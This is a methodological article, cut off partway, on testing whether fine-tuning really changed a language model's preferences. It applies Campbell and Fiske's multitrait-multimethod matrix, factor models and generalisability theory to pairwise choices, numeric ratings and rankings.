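# Testing whether a language model's preferences changed by measuring them in several independent ways

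## Why one test format cannot show that a preference changed

When researchers ask a large language model to choose between outcomes, it often favours some over others fairly consistently. Researchers have begun trying to change which outcomes models favour, but it is hard to measure whether they have succeeded, because training can change a model's answers about what it prefers without changing the underlying preference.

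A preference here is a disposition to favour one outcome over another, inferred from the model's answers or behaviour. The word does not imply that the model feels anything about the outcome.

### From letters to preferences

Eliciting a preference means giving the model a question or situation and scoring its response. The best-known procedure for language models comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They described two possible states of the world as Option A and Option B, then asked the model which it would prefer and told it to reply with only the letter. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a ten per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. They presented each pair ten times in each order and used the share of replies favouring an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it. From many such pairs, they computed a utility for each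 outcome, a number for how much the model favours it, using a Thurstonian model (a statistical model that lets each utility vary around an average). *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) applies the procedure to Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, using pairs of tasks instead of states of the world.

A forced-choice test records only the letters a model picks, and a preference is a hypothesis that explains them. In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car and answered "A" whichever option came first. Taken at face value, its preference changed with the order. When the sum was raised to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when the sum was cut to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a constant "A" is how the model expresses indifference when the question forbids a tie, and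 they show that averaging over the two orders gives utilities that predict other choices better. Their interpretation is sensible, but no single reply showed indifference, and the same answers could also come from a habit of picking the first option whenever the options are close.

Economists separate stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people choose. Mazeika and colleagues rely mainly on stated preferences. Neither kind measures the underlying disposition directly.

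### Rewriting a model's choices

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little more on a small, specific set of examples. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the desired answers become more probable. Fine-tuning meant to change what the model prefers is a preference edit, and the form of the questions and answers in its training data is the training format.

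*Utility Engineering* gives a clear example of such an edit, called utility control. Its stated aim was to "directly reshape the underlying preference structures", whereas other methods only modify surface behaviour. The target preferences came from a simulation of a citizens' assembly, which is a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to settle contentious questions. For each question, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, played six citizens. Each citizen had a profile drawn from 2023 US census data (age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status, state) and a randomly assigned party, Democrat or Republican. Each cast one vote, and the share of votes for the first outcome became the target probability *p*.

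They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to reproduce those shares. The training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers move away from the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[-p\log P_\theta(o_1\mid q)-(1-p)\log P_\theta(o_2\mid q)\big]$$

Here *q* is the question, $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the answer tokens "A" and "B", $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to a token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all training questions. The loss measures how far the model's probabilities for "A" and "B" are from the assembly's vote on each question. If five of the six citizens chose A, the loss is lowest when the model gives "A" a probability of five sixths and "B" one sixth. The model therefore learns how divided the assembly was as well as which side won.

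A second term protects the model's general abilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{l}\lVert h^{l}_{\theta}(x)-h^{l}_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^{2}\Big]$$

Here $h^l$ is the model's activations at layer *l*, $\theta_0$ is the weights before the edit, and *x* is text from a general collection of instructions and responses. The term penalises any change in how the model processes such ordinary text. Training minimised the sum of the two terms.

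The first term in this sum depends on the model only through two tokens at the end of one kind of prompt. The second penalises changes on everyday instructions. A solution that changes only the answers to A-or-B questions would therefore do very well on both. This does not prove that training found such a solution, because a broad shift in values might also incur little penalty if few everyday instructions touch on values. But nothing in the objective favours the broad shift over the narrow one.

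The questions came from 373 outcomes, which can form 69,378 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues sampled 12,746 of these pairs, trained on 10,196 and kept 2,550 for testing. The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions before the edit and 90.6% afterwards. Memory of particular questions cannot explain this large increase, since the test pairs were not in the training set.

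The test questions were new only in how they paired the outcomes, though. The split was by question, not by outcome, so the training and test questions used the same 373 outcomes, and each outcome had appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The wording and the two letters to choose from were also the same as in training.

The experimental appendix, D.4, reports no test outside the pairwise format. The main text adds two observations, one of them about politics. After the edit, the model's utilities over US policy proposals moved away from the tight cluster where most language models sit, and the paper presents this as evidence of significant generalisation. The shift does suggest that the change reached beyond individual pairs. But these utilities also came from forced choices between two options, so the observation covers new subject matter in the same format.

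The other observation does come from a different format. In a separate exercise the model answers open questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and the researchers count how often its answer is the option with the highest utility according to its own pairwise choices. This share fell from 36.6% to 30.0% after the edit, and they describe it as mostly preserved. But the score compares the free answers with the model's own utilities, not with the assembly's votes, so it cannot show whether the free answers moved towards the assembly. It might have fallen because the pairwise choices changed and the free answers did not, or because the edited model became a little less consistent. It might also have held steady on questions about paintings even if the edit had left every free-text opinion on poverty or taxation unchanged.

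The version presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference has the same figures and no additional test formats. In it, Mazeika and colleagues call the edit a proof of concept, which seems accurate.

### Two explanations for one score

The rise to 90.6% has at least two explanations. The model may now favour different outcomes, and so choose different letters. Or it may have learned how to answer this kind of question. When given two options and asked for a single letter, it gives the letter an American panel would probably give, but its dispositions elsewhere haven't changed. This second kind of shift is called a format-bound change.

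A format-bound change is plausible because language models often answer on behalf of others. *Utility Engineering* put a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" before the usual question and obtained whole sets of utilities for simulated politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. One line of prompt produced a coherent and quite different set of A-or-B choices without changing the weights. A model with that ability could match an assembly without acquiring new preferences, by learning to treat the question template as a cue to answer as the assembly would.

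There is also evidence that fine-tuning teaches format quickly. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) reports fine-tuning a model, mT5, on a task whose only answers were "True" and "False". After 300 training steps, 90% of its replies to trivia questions were also "True" or "False", although the prompt included an example of a proper answer. The paper calls this format specialisation and attributes it to the training examples all sharing a format, which training then reinforces more strongly and consistently than anything else. In that experiment the trained format spread to other tasks, whereas the concern here is that a change stays within the trained format. The result still shows that a few hundred steps can teach a model what form an answer should take. The edit of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went through more than ten thousand questions twice,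 which may have been enough to teach it a format too.

The later paper *Amuro and Char* (2024) qualifies this. It starts from the hypothesis that fine-tuning fits a model to a task format, so that the model scores higher when the test uses the same format. Matching the format was crucial for versions of the model OLMo taken from early in its original training, before it had learned to follow instructions well. The dependence should therefore be weaker in a fully trained model like Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, both papers measure ability at tasks, not preferences.

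Some evidence also supports the explanation that the preference changed. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the internal activations of several models and found that, in larger models, the classifiers could recover the utilities nearly as well as the fitted numbers did. If the letters come from an internal representation of how good an outcome is, and the edit changed that representation, the change should also affect anything else that depends on it. An edit could plausibly change a real preference this way. But the classifiers worked much less well in small models, and the published results describe models before any edit.

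So both explanations are live, and more questions of the old kind will not choose between them. A piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is likelier under the one than under the other, and both predict a high score on new A-or-B questions. The point can be put as simple arithmetic. Let $\Delta s$ be the change in the score, $\Delta t$ the part due to a change in preference, and $\Delta m$ the part due to a new way of answering:

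$$\Delta s=\Delta t+\Delta m$$

That is one equation with two unknowns. Another ten thousand questions in the training format would measure $\Delta s$ very precisely but would not help separate $\Delta t$ from $\Delta m$, because $\Delta m$ contributes to every answer.

Rewording the questions can rule out only some effects of the test format. Mazeika and colleagues used seven languages, changed the punctuation, spelling and phrasing, replaced the option labels with others such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2, and placed long software logs before the question. Utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations. They ran these checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, neither of which they had edited. Repeating the checks on the edited Llama model could rule out a habit tied to the letters "A" and "B", but not one tied to picking one of two written outcomes, because every variant still requires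 that choice.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the assembly experiment, the A-or-B answers were both the target of training and the measure of its success. The same problem occurs in schools. *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction*, published by ASCD, an American association of educators, points out that if rising scores on a state's official test reflected more learning, pupils should show similar gains on other tests, but that gains on high-stakes tests do not appear to carry over to lower-stakes ones. Writing more questions for the official test could not have revealed this.

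A preference change also matters outside the test, where people ask a language model to draft advice or run errands on a computer and rarely ask it to choose between two labelled outcomes by giving a letter. Even in an unedited model, a ranking obtained from such choices may not determine what the model does in other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), attaching a higher-ranked outcome to success did not reliably improve a model's work.

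### Asking in several unlike ways

Researchers can do what the schools' critics did and look at other tests. Suppose the assembly prefers a national carbon tax to a large cash gift for the model, and the unedited model tends to prefer the gift. After the edit, a researcher can ask the model to rate each outcome alone on a scale from 0 to 10, to rank a dozen outcomes, or to write a paragraph on which it would rather see. The researcher can also set a task in which the model loses points for favouring one of them, and give the unedited model all the same tests for comparison. If the preference itself changed, the edited model should favour the carbon tax more than the unedited model does on every test, though by different amounts and with some noise. If the model only learned new answers to A-or-B questions, it will choose the tax on those questions, but its results on the other tests will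 stay close to the unedited model's. Psychologists have had a formal version of this comparison since 1959, when Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

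## The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. He thought this was far too high to reflect the teachers themselves and attributed it to a halo effect, in which a rater who likes a teacher rates everything about them more highly. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat such effects as normal in psychological measurement. They describe every test as a trait-method unit, which combines a trait, the thing the tester wants to measure, with a method, the way of eliciting and scoring it. For example, A-or-B questions about policies and 0-to-10 ratings of the same policies are two units that share a trait but use different methods. A method effect is the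 part of a score that comes from the method.

Whether something counts as trait or method depends on the tester's purpose. A tendency to agree with any statement distorts the results of an attitude survey, but a psychologist may want to measure that tendency itself.

### Why two traits and two methods

If a model's ratings and pairwise choices of the same policies agree, the cause may be the preference itself or a habit that affects both methods, such as favouring whichever policy has the longer description. Measuring one trait isn't enough to separate these explanations, but adding a second, unrelated trait helps. A shared habit should make the two methods agree on that trait too, and should even make ratings on one trait agree with choices on the other.

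Measuring two traits with one method is just as ambiguous. In a 1957 study by Campbell and a colleague, interviews with 57 people gave a correlation of 0.64 between attitude to one's father and attitude to one's boss. The study also measured attitude to the boss with a checklist of descriptive traits, and the checklist results correlated at −0.10 with those from the interviews. The 0.64 is therefore better evidence of an effect of the interview method than of the general attitude to authority it would suggest on its own.

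### The four kinds of entry

The matrix lists every trait-method unit along both sides and gives the correlation between each pair, calculated across many respondents. Its entries are of four kinds:

- **Reliabilities** (same trait, same method): how far a measurement agrees with its own repetition.
- **Validity values** (same trait, different methods): for example, ratings of climate policies against choices between them.
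- **Same-method values** (different traits, same method): two unrelated preferences, both taken from ratings.
- **Baseline values** (different traits, different methods): scores with neither trait nor method in common.

The names in the last two lines are plain substitutes for Campbell and Fiske's "heterotrait-monomethod" and "heterotrait-heteromethod". Campbell and Fiske see reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between attempts to measure the same trait through methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible.

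Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading the matrix. The first concerns convergent validity, the agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. The correlations that show this agreement, called validity values, should be clearly above zero and large enough to justify further study. The other three criteria concern discriminant validity, the evidence that measures of different traits are distinct. A validity value should exceed the correlations in its row and column between measures that share neither trait nor method. It should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Finally, the pattern of correlations among the traits should be the same whichever methods are used.

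Campbell and Fiske found that published data rarely met their criteria. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. Similarly, hunger and thirst in rats, both measured by running in an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as high as each measure correlated with itself when repeated.

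In their best example, 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves on 22 traits, and staff and teammates rated them on the same traits. For assertiveness, the three validity values were 0.71, 0.48 and 0.46, and only one baseline value exceeded any of them, by a trivial margin. The 0.71 was between the staff and teammate ratings, but the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before giving their own, so those two methods were not independent.

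### Deriving the criteria from a score equation

The logic becomes exact once the score is written as a sum, in the form that later became standard:

$$X_{tm}=\lambda_{tm}T_t+w_mM_m+e_{tm}$$

Here $X_{tm}$ is a respondent's score on trait *t* by method *m*, $T_t$ is the respondent's standing on the trait, and $M_m$ is how the respondent reacts to that way of asking. The loading $\lambda_{tm}$ is how strongly the score depends on the trait, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The method weight $w_m$ is likewise how strongly it depends on the method, and $e_{tm}$ is random error.

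$M_m$ varies between respondents, and *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* (Maul, 2013) criticizes the usual name "method factor" on this ground. If a method raises everyone's score by the same amount, no correlation changes, so the matrix cannot reveal the effect.

Put every quantity on a scale with variance 1, and assume that traits, methods and errors are unrelated to one another. The correlation between two separate measurements is then

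$$r(X_{tm},X_{t'm'})=\lambda_{tm}\lambda_{t'm'}\,r(T_t,T_{t'})+w_mw_{m'}\,r(M_m,M_{m'})$$

The first term is what the scores share through their traits, and the second is what they share through their methods. If the two traits are unrelated and the two methods are too, each kind of entry has a simpler formula. The last column gives its value when every loading is 0.5 and every method weight is 0.6.

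| Pair of scores | Correlation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method (reliability) | $\lambda^2+w^2$ | 0.61 |
| Same trait, different methods (validity) | $\lambda\lambda'$ | 0.25 |
| Different traits, same method | $w^2$ | 0.36 |
| Different traits, different methods (baseline) | 0 | 0.00 |

Scores for two unrelated preferences measured by the same method correlate more strongly (0.36) than scores for one preference measured by two methods (0.25). The 0.36 is common-method variance, which is variation that scores share only because they come from the same method. It makes up more than half of the 0.61 reliability, so the problem can't be detected from the reliability alone.

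In practice, methods overlap. If the two methods in the example correlate at 0.5, the second term adds 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 to every entry that compares them. The validity value rises to 0.43, which looks much better, but the baseline rises to 0.18, so the gap between them is still 0.25. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske judge a validity value by how far it exceeds the baseline, and think this relative validity may be the most a tester can achieve.

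Related traits can also raise the baseline. In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, knowledge of mechanical facts and knowledge of electrical facts correlated at 0.45 and 0.49 even when one test used words and the other pictures. People who work with machines may know both subjects, or both tests may have rewarded skill at multiple-choice questions. The matrix cannot distinguish between these explanations, so Campbell and Fiske advise including at least two traits that the tester expects to be independent.

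### A matrix that passes and one that fails

Suppose a researcher measures two unrelated preferences in a large number of language models: one for strict climate policy (C) and one for preserving old works of art (A). The methods are pairwise choices (1), ratings from 0 to 10 (2), and paragraphs that human readers score (3). The loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the same for both preferences, and the method weights are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The methods are independent. The equation then gives this matrix, with reliabilities in brackets:

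| | C1 | A1 | C2 | A2 | C3 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | (0.80) | | | | | |
| **A1** | 0.16 | (0.80) | | | | |
| **C2** | 0.56 | 0.00 | (0.74) | | | |
| **A2** | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.25 | (0.74) | | |
| **C3** | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 | (0.58) | |
| **A3** | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.09 | (0.58) |

For both the climate and art preferences, the validity values are 0.56 between choices and ratings (C1 with C2), 0.56 between choices and paragraphs (C1 with C3) and 0.49 between ratings and paragraphs (C2 with C3). All six values are substantial and exceed the baseline, which is zero throughout. The same-method values are 0.16 for choices, 0.25 for ratings and 0.09 for paragraphs, so the lowest validity value is nearly twice the highest same-method value. The criterion about patterns does not apply because two traits have only one relation between them, and a pattern needs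 at least three traits.

Now exchange the loadings and the method weights. The loadings become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, and the weights 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7:

| | C1 | A1 | C2 | A2 | C3 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C1** | (0.80) | | | | | |
| **A1** | 0.64 | (0.80) | | | | |
| **C2** | 0.20 | 0.00 | (0.74) | | | |
| **A2** | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.49 | (0.74) | | |
| **C3** | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 | (0.58) | |
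| **A3** | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.49 | (0.58) |

The reliabilities are the same as in the first matrix, so a researcher who only repeated each test would see no difference. But the validity values have dropped to 0.20, 0.12 and 0.15. They still exceed the baseline, so each score reflects the preference slightly, but they are far below the same-method values of 0.64, 0.49 and 0.49. A model that strongly prefers strict climate policy in pairwise choices will probably also show a strong preference for old art in pairwise choices, and its ratings of climate policy will be hard to predict from either.

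Campbell and Fiske give three possible explanations for disagreement between methods. Both methods may measure the trait poorly. One may measure the trait while the other measures something else, and high baseline values can be a clue to what that is. Or there may be no single trait, only separate tendencies that each appear under particular conditions. The third explanation matters most for preferences, because it would mean there is no general disposition to measure.

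Campbell and Fiske consider agreement between two clearly different methods enough to show convergence, but they hold that discrimination is never complete. A tester who shows that a measure of climate preference is distinct from a measure of art preference has not shown that it is also distinct from, say, a liking for whatever sounds responsible.

### Correcting for unreliability

Random error lowers every correlation it touches, so a validity value may be low because the methods disagree or because one of them is noisy. The usual remedy estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

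$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. In the study of schoolchildren, the ratings of courtesy had a reliability of 0.82, but the word-association measure had a reliability of only 0.28. The correction raises the validity value from 0.13 to 0.27, but it also raises the correlation between rated courtesy and rated honesty from 0.74 to 0.91. The validity value is still much lower than that correlation, so the conclusion does not change.

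The formula removes random error but not method effects, because a method effect that recurs on every repetition counts as reliable. In the failing matrix, the corrected correlation between ratings and paragraphs is still only 0.23, while the correlation between the two unrelated preferences is 0.84 when both are measured from paragraphs.

### From rules of thumb to factor models

The criteria set no threshold for "large enough", and there is no agreed verdict on a matrix that meets a criterion in most rows but not all. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, record this objection, which dates from 1969, and two others. One is that the criteria mix method effects with random error unless the tester corrects for it. The other is that they rest on unstated assumptions that methods are unrelated to each other and to the traits, and that a method affects all traits equally. The assumption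 of equal effects can badly mislead the tester. If a method has a weight of 0.6 for one preference and 0.1 for another, the same-method value is only 0.06, and the tester misses the strong effect on the first preference.

Campbell and Fiske considered summary statistics but rejected them as premature. They wanted psychologists to use the matrix to improve their tests, by seeing which methods to replace and which concepts to clarify, rather than to pass final judgement on existing tests. That was reasonable for a field still developing its tests, but it doesn't help someone who must decide whether a particular result is real.

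The simplest way to estimate how much of the variance comes from the method and how much from the trait is to subtract average correlations. In an example that Schmitt and Stults take from a 1980 study, five raters (the methods) scored people on four aspects of performance (the traits). The average correlation was 0.29 when both rater and aspect differed, 0.52 for different aspects scored by the same rater, and 0.42 for the same aspect scored by different raters. The method's share of the variance is 0.52 − 0.29 = 0.23, and the trait's share is 0.42 − 0.29 = 0.13. These figures describe the matrix as a whole and can't be used to identify an individual bad test.

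In principle, confirmatory factor analysis answers all three objections. The researcher treats the score equation as a hypothesis and states in advance which trait and which method lie behind each score. A program then searches for the loadings, method weights and correlations that best reproduce the observed matrix, and gives a standard error for each estimate. The model has a separate term for random error and allows methods to correlate and to affect traits unequally. The researcher can also remove the trait factors and test how much worse the model fits.

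The full model is often difficult to estimate. In *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Brannick and Spector (1990) fitted it to 18 published matrices and had problems with 17. The program failed to converge 12 times, and many of the estimates it did produce were impossible, such as negative variances or correlations above 1. These problems may arise because real data come close to certain patterns of equal loadings, for which infinitely many sets of parameter values reproduce the same matrix equally well. Small samples were not the main cause.

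The matrix must also be large enough to estimate the model. The worked example has two traits and three methods, which yield 15 correlations, but the full model has 16 unknowns: six loadings, six method weights, one correlation between the traits and three between the methods. It therefore can't be solved without further assumptions. Brannick and Spector put the minimum at three traits and three methods, or four of one and two of the other.

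A simpler model drops the method factors and lets the leftover parts of any two scores from the same method correlate freely. It has ten unknowns in the worked example. Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, compared the two models on 255 matrices that they built from a survey of American schoolboys. The full model gave a proper solution for 24% of them and the simpler one for 99%. On simulated data, where they knew the true values, the simpler model's estimates were also more accurate. The simpler model assumes that different methods share nothing, though, and a tester may need to check that assumption.

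The factor models have not ended the arguments over interpretation either. Several researchers reanalysed the ratings of trainee psychologists, with different results. Campbell and Fiske had doubted that "unshakable poise" was a distinct trait. One factor analysis cast doubt on "cheerful" instead, and another kept all five traits studied.

In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) return to the 1959 comparisons because experts still disagree about which factor model to use. They measure each trait-method unit with several questions where possible, use a factor model only to remove random error, and then test whether the average validity value exceeds the other averages. Their data cover 18,047 eighth-grade pupils in four countries and five traits, such as interest and achievement, with five school subjects serving as the methods. Validity values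 averaged 0.43, which was 0.28 above the baseline but only 0.04 above the same-method values. The sample was large enough to make even that small second margin statistically clear. For most purposes, this approach seems to answer the rule-of-thumb objection better than the full factor model does, since it gives a number and an error for each criterion without estimating more than the data can support.

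### Generalisability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues took a different approach in 1972. In generalisability theory, a score is one draw from a universe of scores that the tester would have accepted instead, using other raters, other question formats or other days. Each such source of variation is a facet. The researcher crosses the facets in one design and splits the total variance into components. For a single trait, several methods and several repeats of each, three components matter: $\sigma^2_p$, stable differences between respondents; $\sigma^2_{pm}$, differences that depend on the method; and $\sigma^2_e$, what changes from one repeat to the next. The generalisability coefficient is

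$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{pm}}{n_m}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_m n_r}}$$

where $n_m$ is the number of methods and $n_r$ the number of repeats per method. It estimates how well the average score would agree with the average from a fresh set of methods.

With the earlier loading of 0.5 and method weight of 0.6, the components are 0.25 for the trait, 0.36 for the method and 0.39 for error. One method used once gives a coefficient of 0.25, which equals the validity value. Repeating that method shrinks the error term but not the method term, so the coefficient cannot exceed 0.25 / 0.61, or 0.41, however many times the method is repeated. Five methods used once each give 0.63. The same formula applies to language models. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), the corresponding components are 0.0279, 0.1963 and 0.3279, which give a coefficient of 0.348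 with five instruments (specific sets of prompts with their scoring rules) and five repeats.

This coefficient reflects only how respondents compare with each other. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats both the language model and the prompt as facets, and reports this coefficient alongside an absolute one that also counts shifts common to every case. Neither coefficient tests discriminant validity. A set of methods could generalise very well and still measure the wrong trait, so the second trait in Campbell and Fiske's design is still needed.

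The theory also assumes that the methods are a fair sample from the universe. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, distinguish interchangeable methods, such as students picked at random to rate a professor, from structurally different ones, such as a patient's own report and a parent's. For structurally different methods, they recommend choosing one as a reference and measuring how the others depart from it. In their simulations, models that gave every method its own factor became unstable more often on data from structurally different methods, and the usual measures of fit often failed to reveal the mistake. Pairwise choices, paragraphs and choices that require the model to give something up are structurally different methods. They are not a random sample from a pool, so a coefficient calculated over them is weak evidence of what another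 kind of method would show.

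## Traits, methods and subjects when the respondent is a language model

A researcher building a multitrait-multimethod matrix for language models has to decide what counts as a trait, how to score each method and, hardest of all, who the respondents are.

### What counts as the trait

The smallest possible trait is a single comparison, such as whether the model favours a national carbon tax over receiving $500,000. Both outcomes are on the list that Mazeika and colleagues used. Methods agree on this trait if they all rank the same outcome first. This is a weak test, because four methods that gave random results would all rank the tax first one time in 16. A single comparison also doesn't measure how strong the preference is, so it would miss an edit that turned a slight preference into a strong one.

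The trait can instead be a ranking over many outcomes. Two methods then agree to the extent that they order the outcomes alike, which can be measured with a correlation. A high correlation over a long list is unlikely to arise by chance, but the two methods can still order the one pair that matters differently.

The broadest trait a researcher can measure is a value, such as environmental protection, scored by averaging over many outcomes. For *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) started with an expert panel's 48 principles for AI in teaching, grouped into eight dimensions. Autenrieth turned these into 144 scenarios and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to choose between every pair. In one scenario the AI shows a learner several examples and asks what pattern they notice, and in another it explains the rule first. An analyst can use the data to measure which of these two the model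 prefers, where each stands among the 144, or how the model scores on a whole dimension. Averaging over a dimension reduces noise, but it can also hide disagreement between methods. If a model rates one environmental policy higher but chooses another, its average scores under the two methods may still match.

Treating the trait as a ranking assumes that the model has only one. GPT-5.1's choices nearly fit a single ranking, since 99.78% of the sampled triples of scenarios contained no cycle (preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X). But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several hidden rankings predict models' choices better than one does, in tests such as picking the funnier joke and deciding whom to sacrifice in a moral dilemma. If so, two methods may disagree because each draws on a different ranking. A ranking still seems the natural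 trait for an edit like the citizens' assembly, which aimed at 373 outcomes at once.

### Pairwise choice and the Thurstonian model

Suppose a researcher asks the A-or-B question about the carbon tax and the money ten times in each order. The model chooses the tax in all ten trials when it comes first, but in only four of ten when it comes second. The tax's overall share is 14 out of 20, or 0.7. The gap between ten and four is an option-order effect, the typical method effect of pairwise choice. Its direction depends on the model. GPT-4o leaned towards "A" when its preferences were weak, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

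The Thurstonian model converts such shares into utilities. It assumes that each outcome *i* has a utility that varies from one comparison to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The respondent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, with mean $\mu_i-\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2$, so the probability of choosing *i* over *j* is

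$$P(i\succ j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose the tax has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the money has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The numerator is 0.6 and the denominator is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, so the probability is Φ(0.6), or 0.73, close to the observed 0.7. In practice, a program starts with the observed shares and adjusts the means and variances of all the outcomes until the predicted probabilities match those shares as well as possible. For GPT-5.1, Autenrieth's fitted utilities predicted 92.79% of the choices.

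The scale of these utilities is arbitrary. Adding the same number to every mean leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Pairwise choices therefore show only where an outcome stands relative to the others in the set. If training made a model favour every outcome more by the same amount, its ratings might rise, but its pairwise utilities would not change.

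The method also needs many questions. Autenrieth's 144 scenarios form 10,296 pairs, and asking about each pair ten times took 102,960 calls to the model. Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only a sample. After each round of questions, they refitted the utilities and focused on pairs whose utilities seemed close and on outcomes with few comparisons.

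A forced choice also produces a ranking when the model might otherwise decline to give one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the additional answers "equal preference" and "depends". When asked what they preferred, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A low-confidence utility from forced choices may therefore describe a preference that the model would not state if it could answer neutrally.

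### Numeric rating

The researcher describes the carbon tax alone and asks the model to rate from 0 to 10 how much it would like the tax to happen. The researcher asks the same about the money in a separate prompt. If the model answers 7 both times, the preference seems to have disappeared, but it may just be too small to show on this scale.

Such ties are common because models tend to reuse a few favourite numbers, an effect called heaping. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked models to rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. One remedy is to use the probability $P(k)$ that the model gives to each number *k* on the scale, instead of only the number it prints:

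$$s=\frac{\sum_k k\,P(k)}{\sum_k P(k)}$$

Suppose the model rates the tax 7 with probability 0.6, 8 with probability 0.3 and 5 with probability 0.1. The score is the weighted average, 7.1. If the probabilities for the money are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, its score is 6.7, and the two no longer tie. With this correction, Licht and colleagues found that ratings matched human judgements at least as well as pairwise comparisons did. The correction helps less when a model puts nearly all its probability on one number, as the larger Llama model often did. The researchers also stopped the scale at 9 because some models write 10 as two tokens, which complicates the calculation.

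Scores also depend on the design of the scale. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score the same texts on 16 scales that differed in length and in whether they allowed decimals or negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved scores by about a tenth of the scale on average and shifted roughly 20% of texts between the low, middle and high thirds. Giving the models a detailed rubric made almost no difference. The effect was largest for toxicity, apparently because models treated 0 as "not toxic" even on scales where it was the midpoint. A 0 out of 10 on a preference scale is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean strong dislike or no interest. Both papers had models score texts rather than outcomes they might prefer, but heaping and scale effects seem to come from how models use numbers, so they probably affect preference ratings too.

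### Ranking a list

In a ranking task, the model gets a dozen outcomes in random order and sorts them from most to least preferred. An outcome in place *k* of *n* can score (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − 1), so first place earns 1 and last place 0. If the tax comes third in one trial and sixth in another, it scores 0.82 and 0.55, which average 0.68. One reply orders all 66 pairs, so ranking needs far fewer replies than pairwise choice.

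The drawback is that the order of the list can change the answer. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) asked three small models to rank films or books for a particular user, and presented the same 25 items in 20 different orders. They calculated the rankings from token probabilities instead of random sampling, so only the order of the list could alter the result. Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.58 to 0.70. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they reverse, so the rankings put 15% to 21% of pairs in opposite orders.

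Combining rankings from three shuffled lists raised agreement to between 0.72 and 0.80. Another correction gave items at each list position a more equal chance of reaching the top five in the case examined, but its rankings were the least stable, with a tau below 0.13. Checking that no position has an advantage on average is therefore not enough to show that rankings are stable. The models had only three to seven billion parameters, and larger ones may give more stable rankings.

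### Free text

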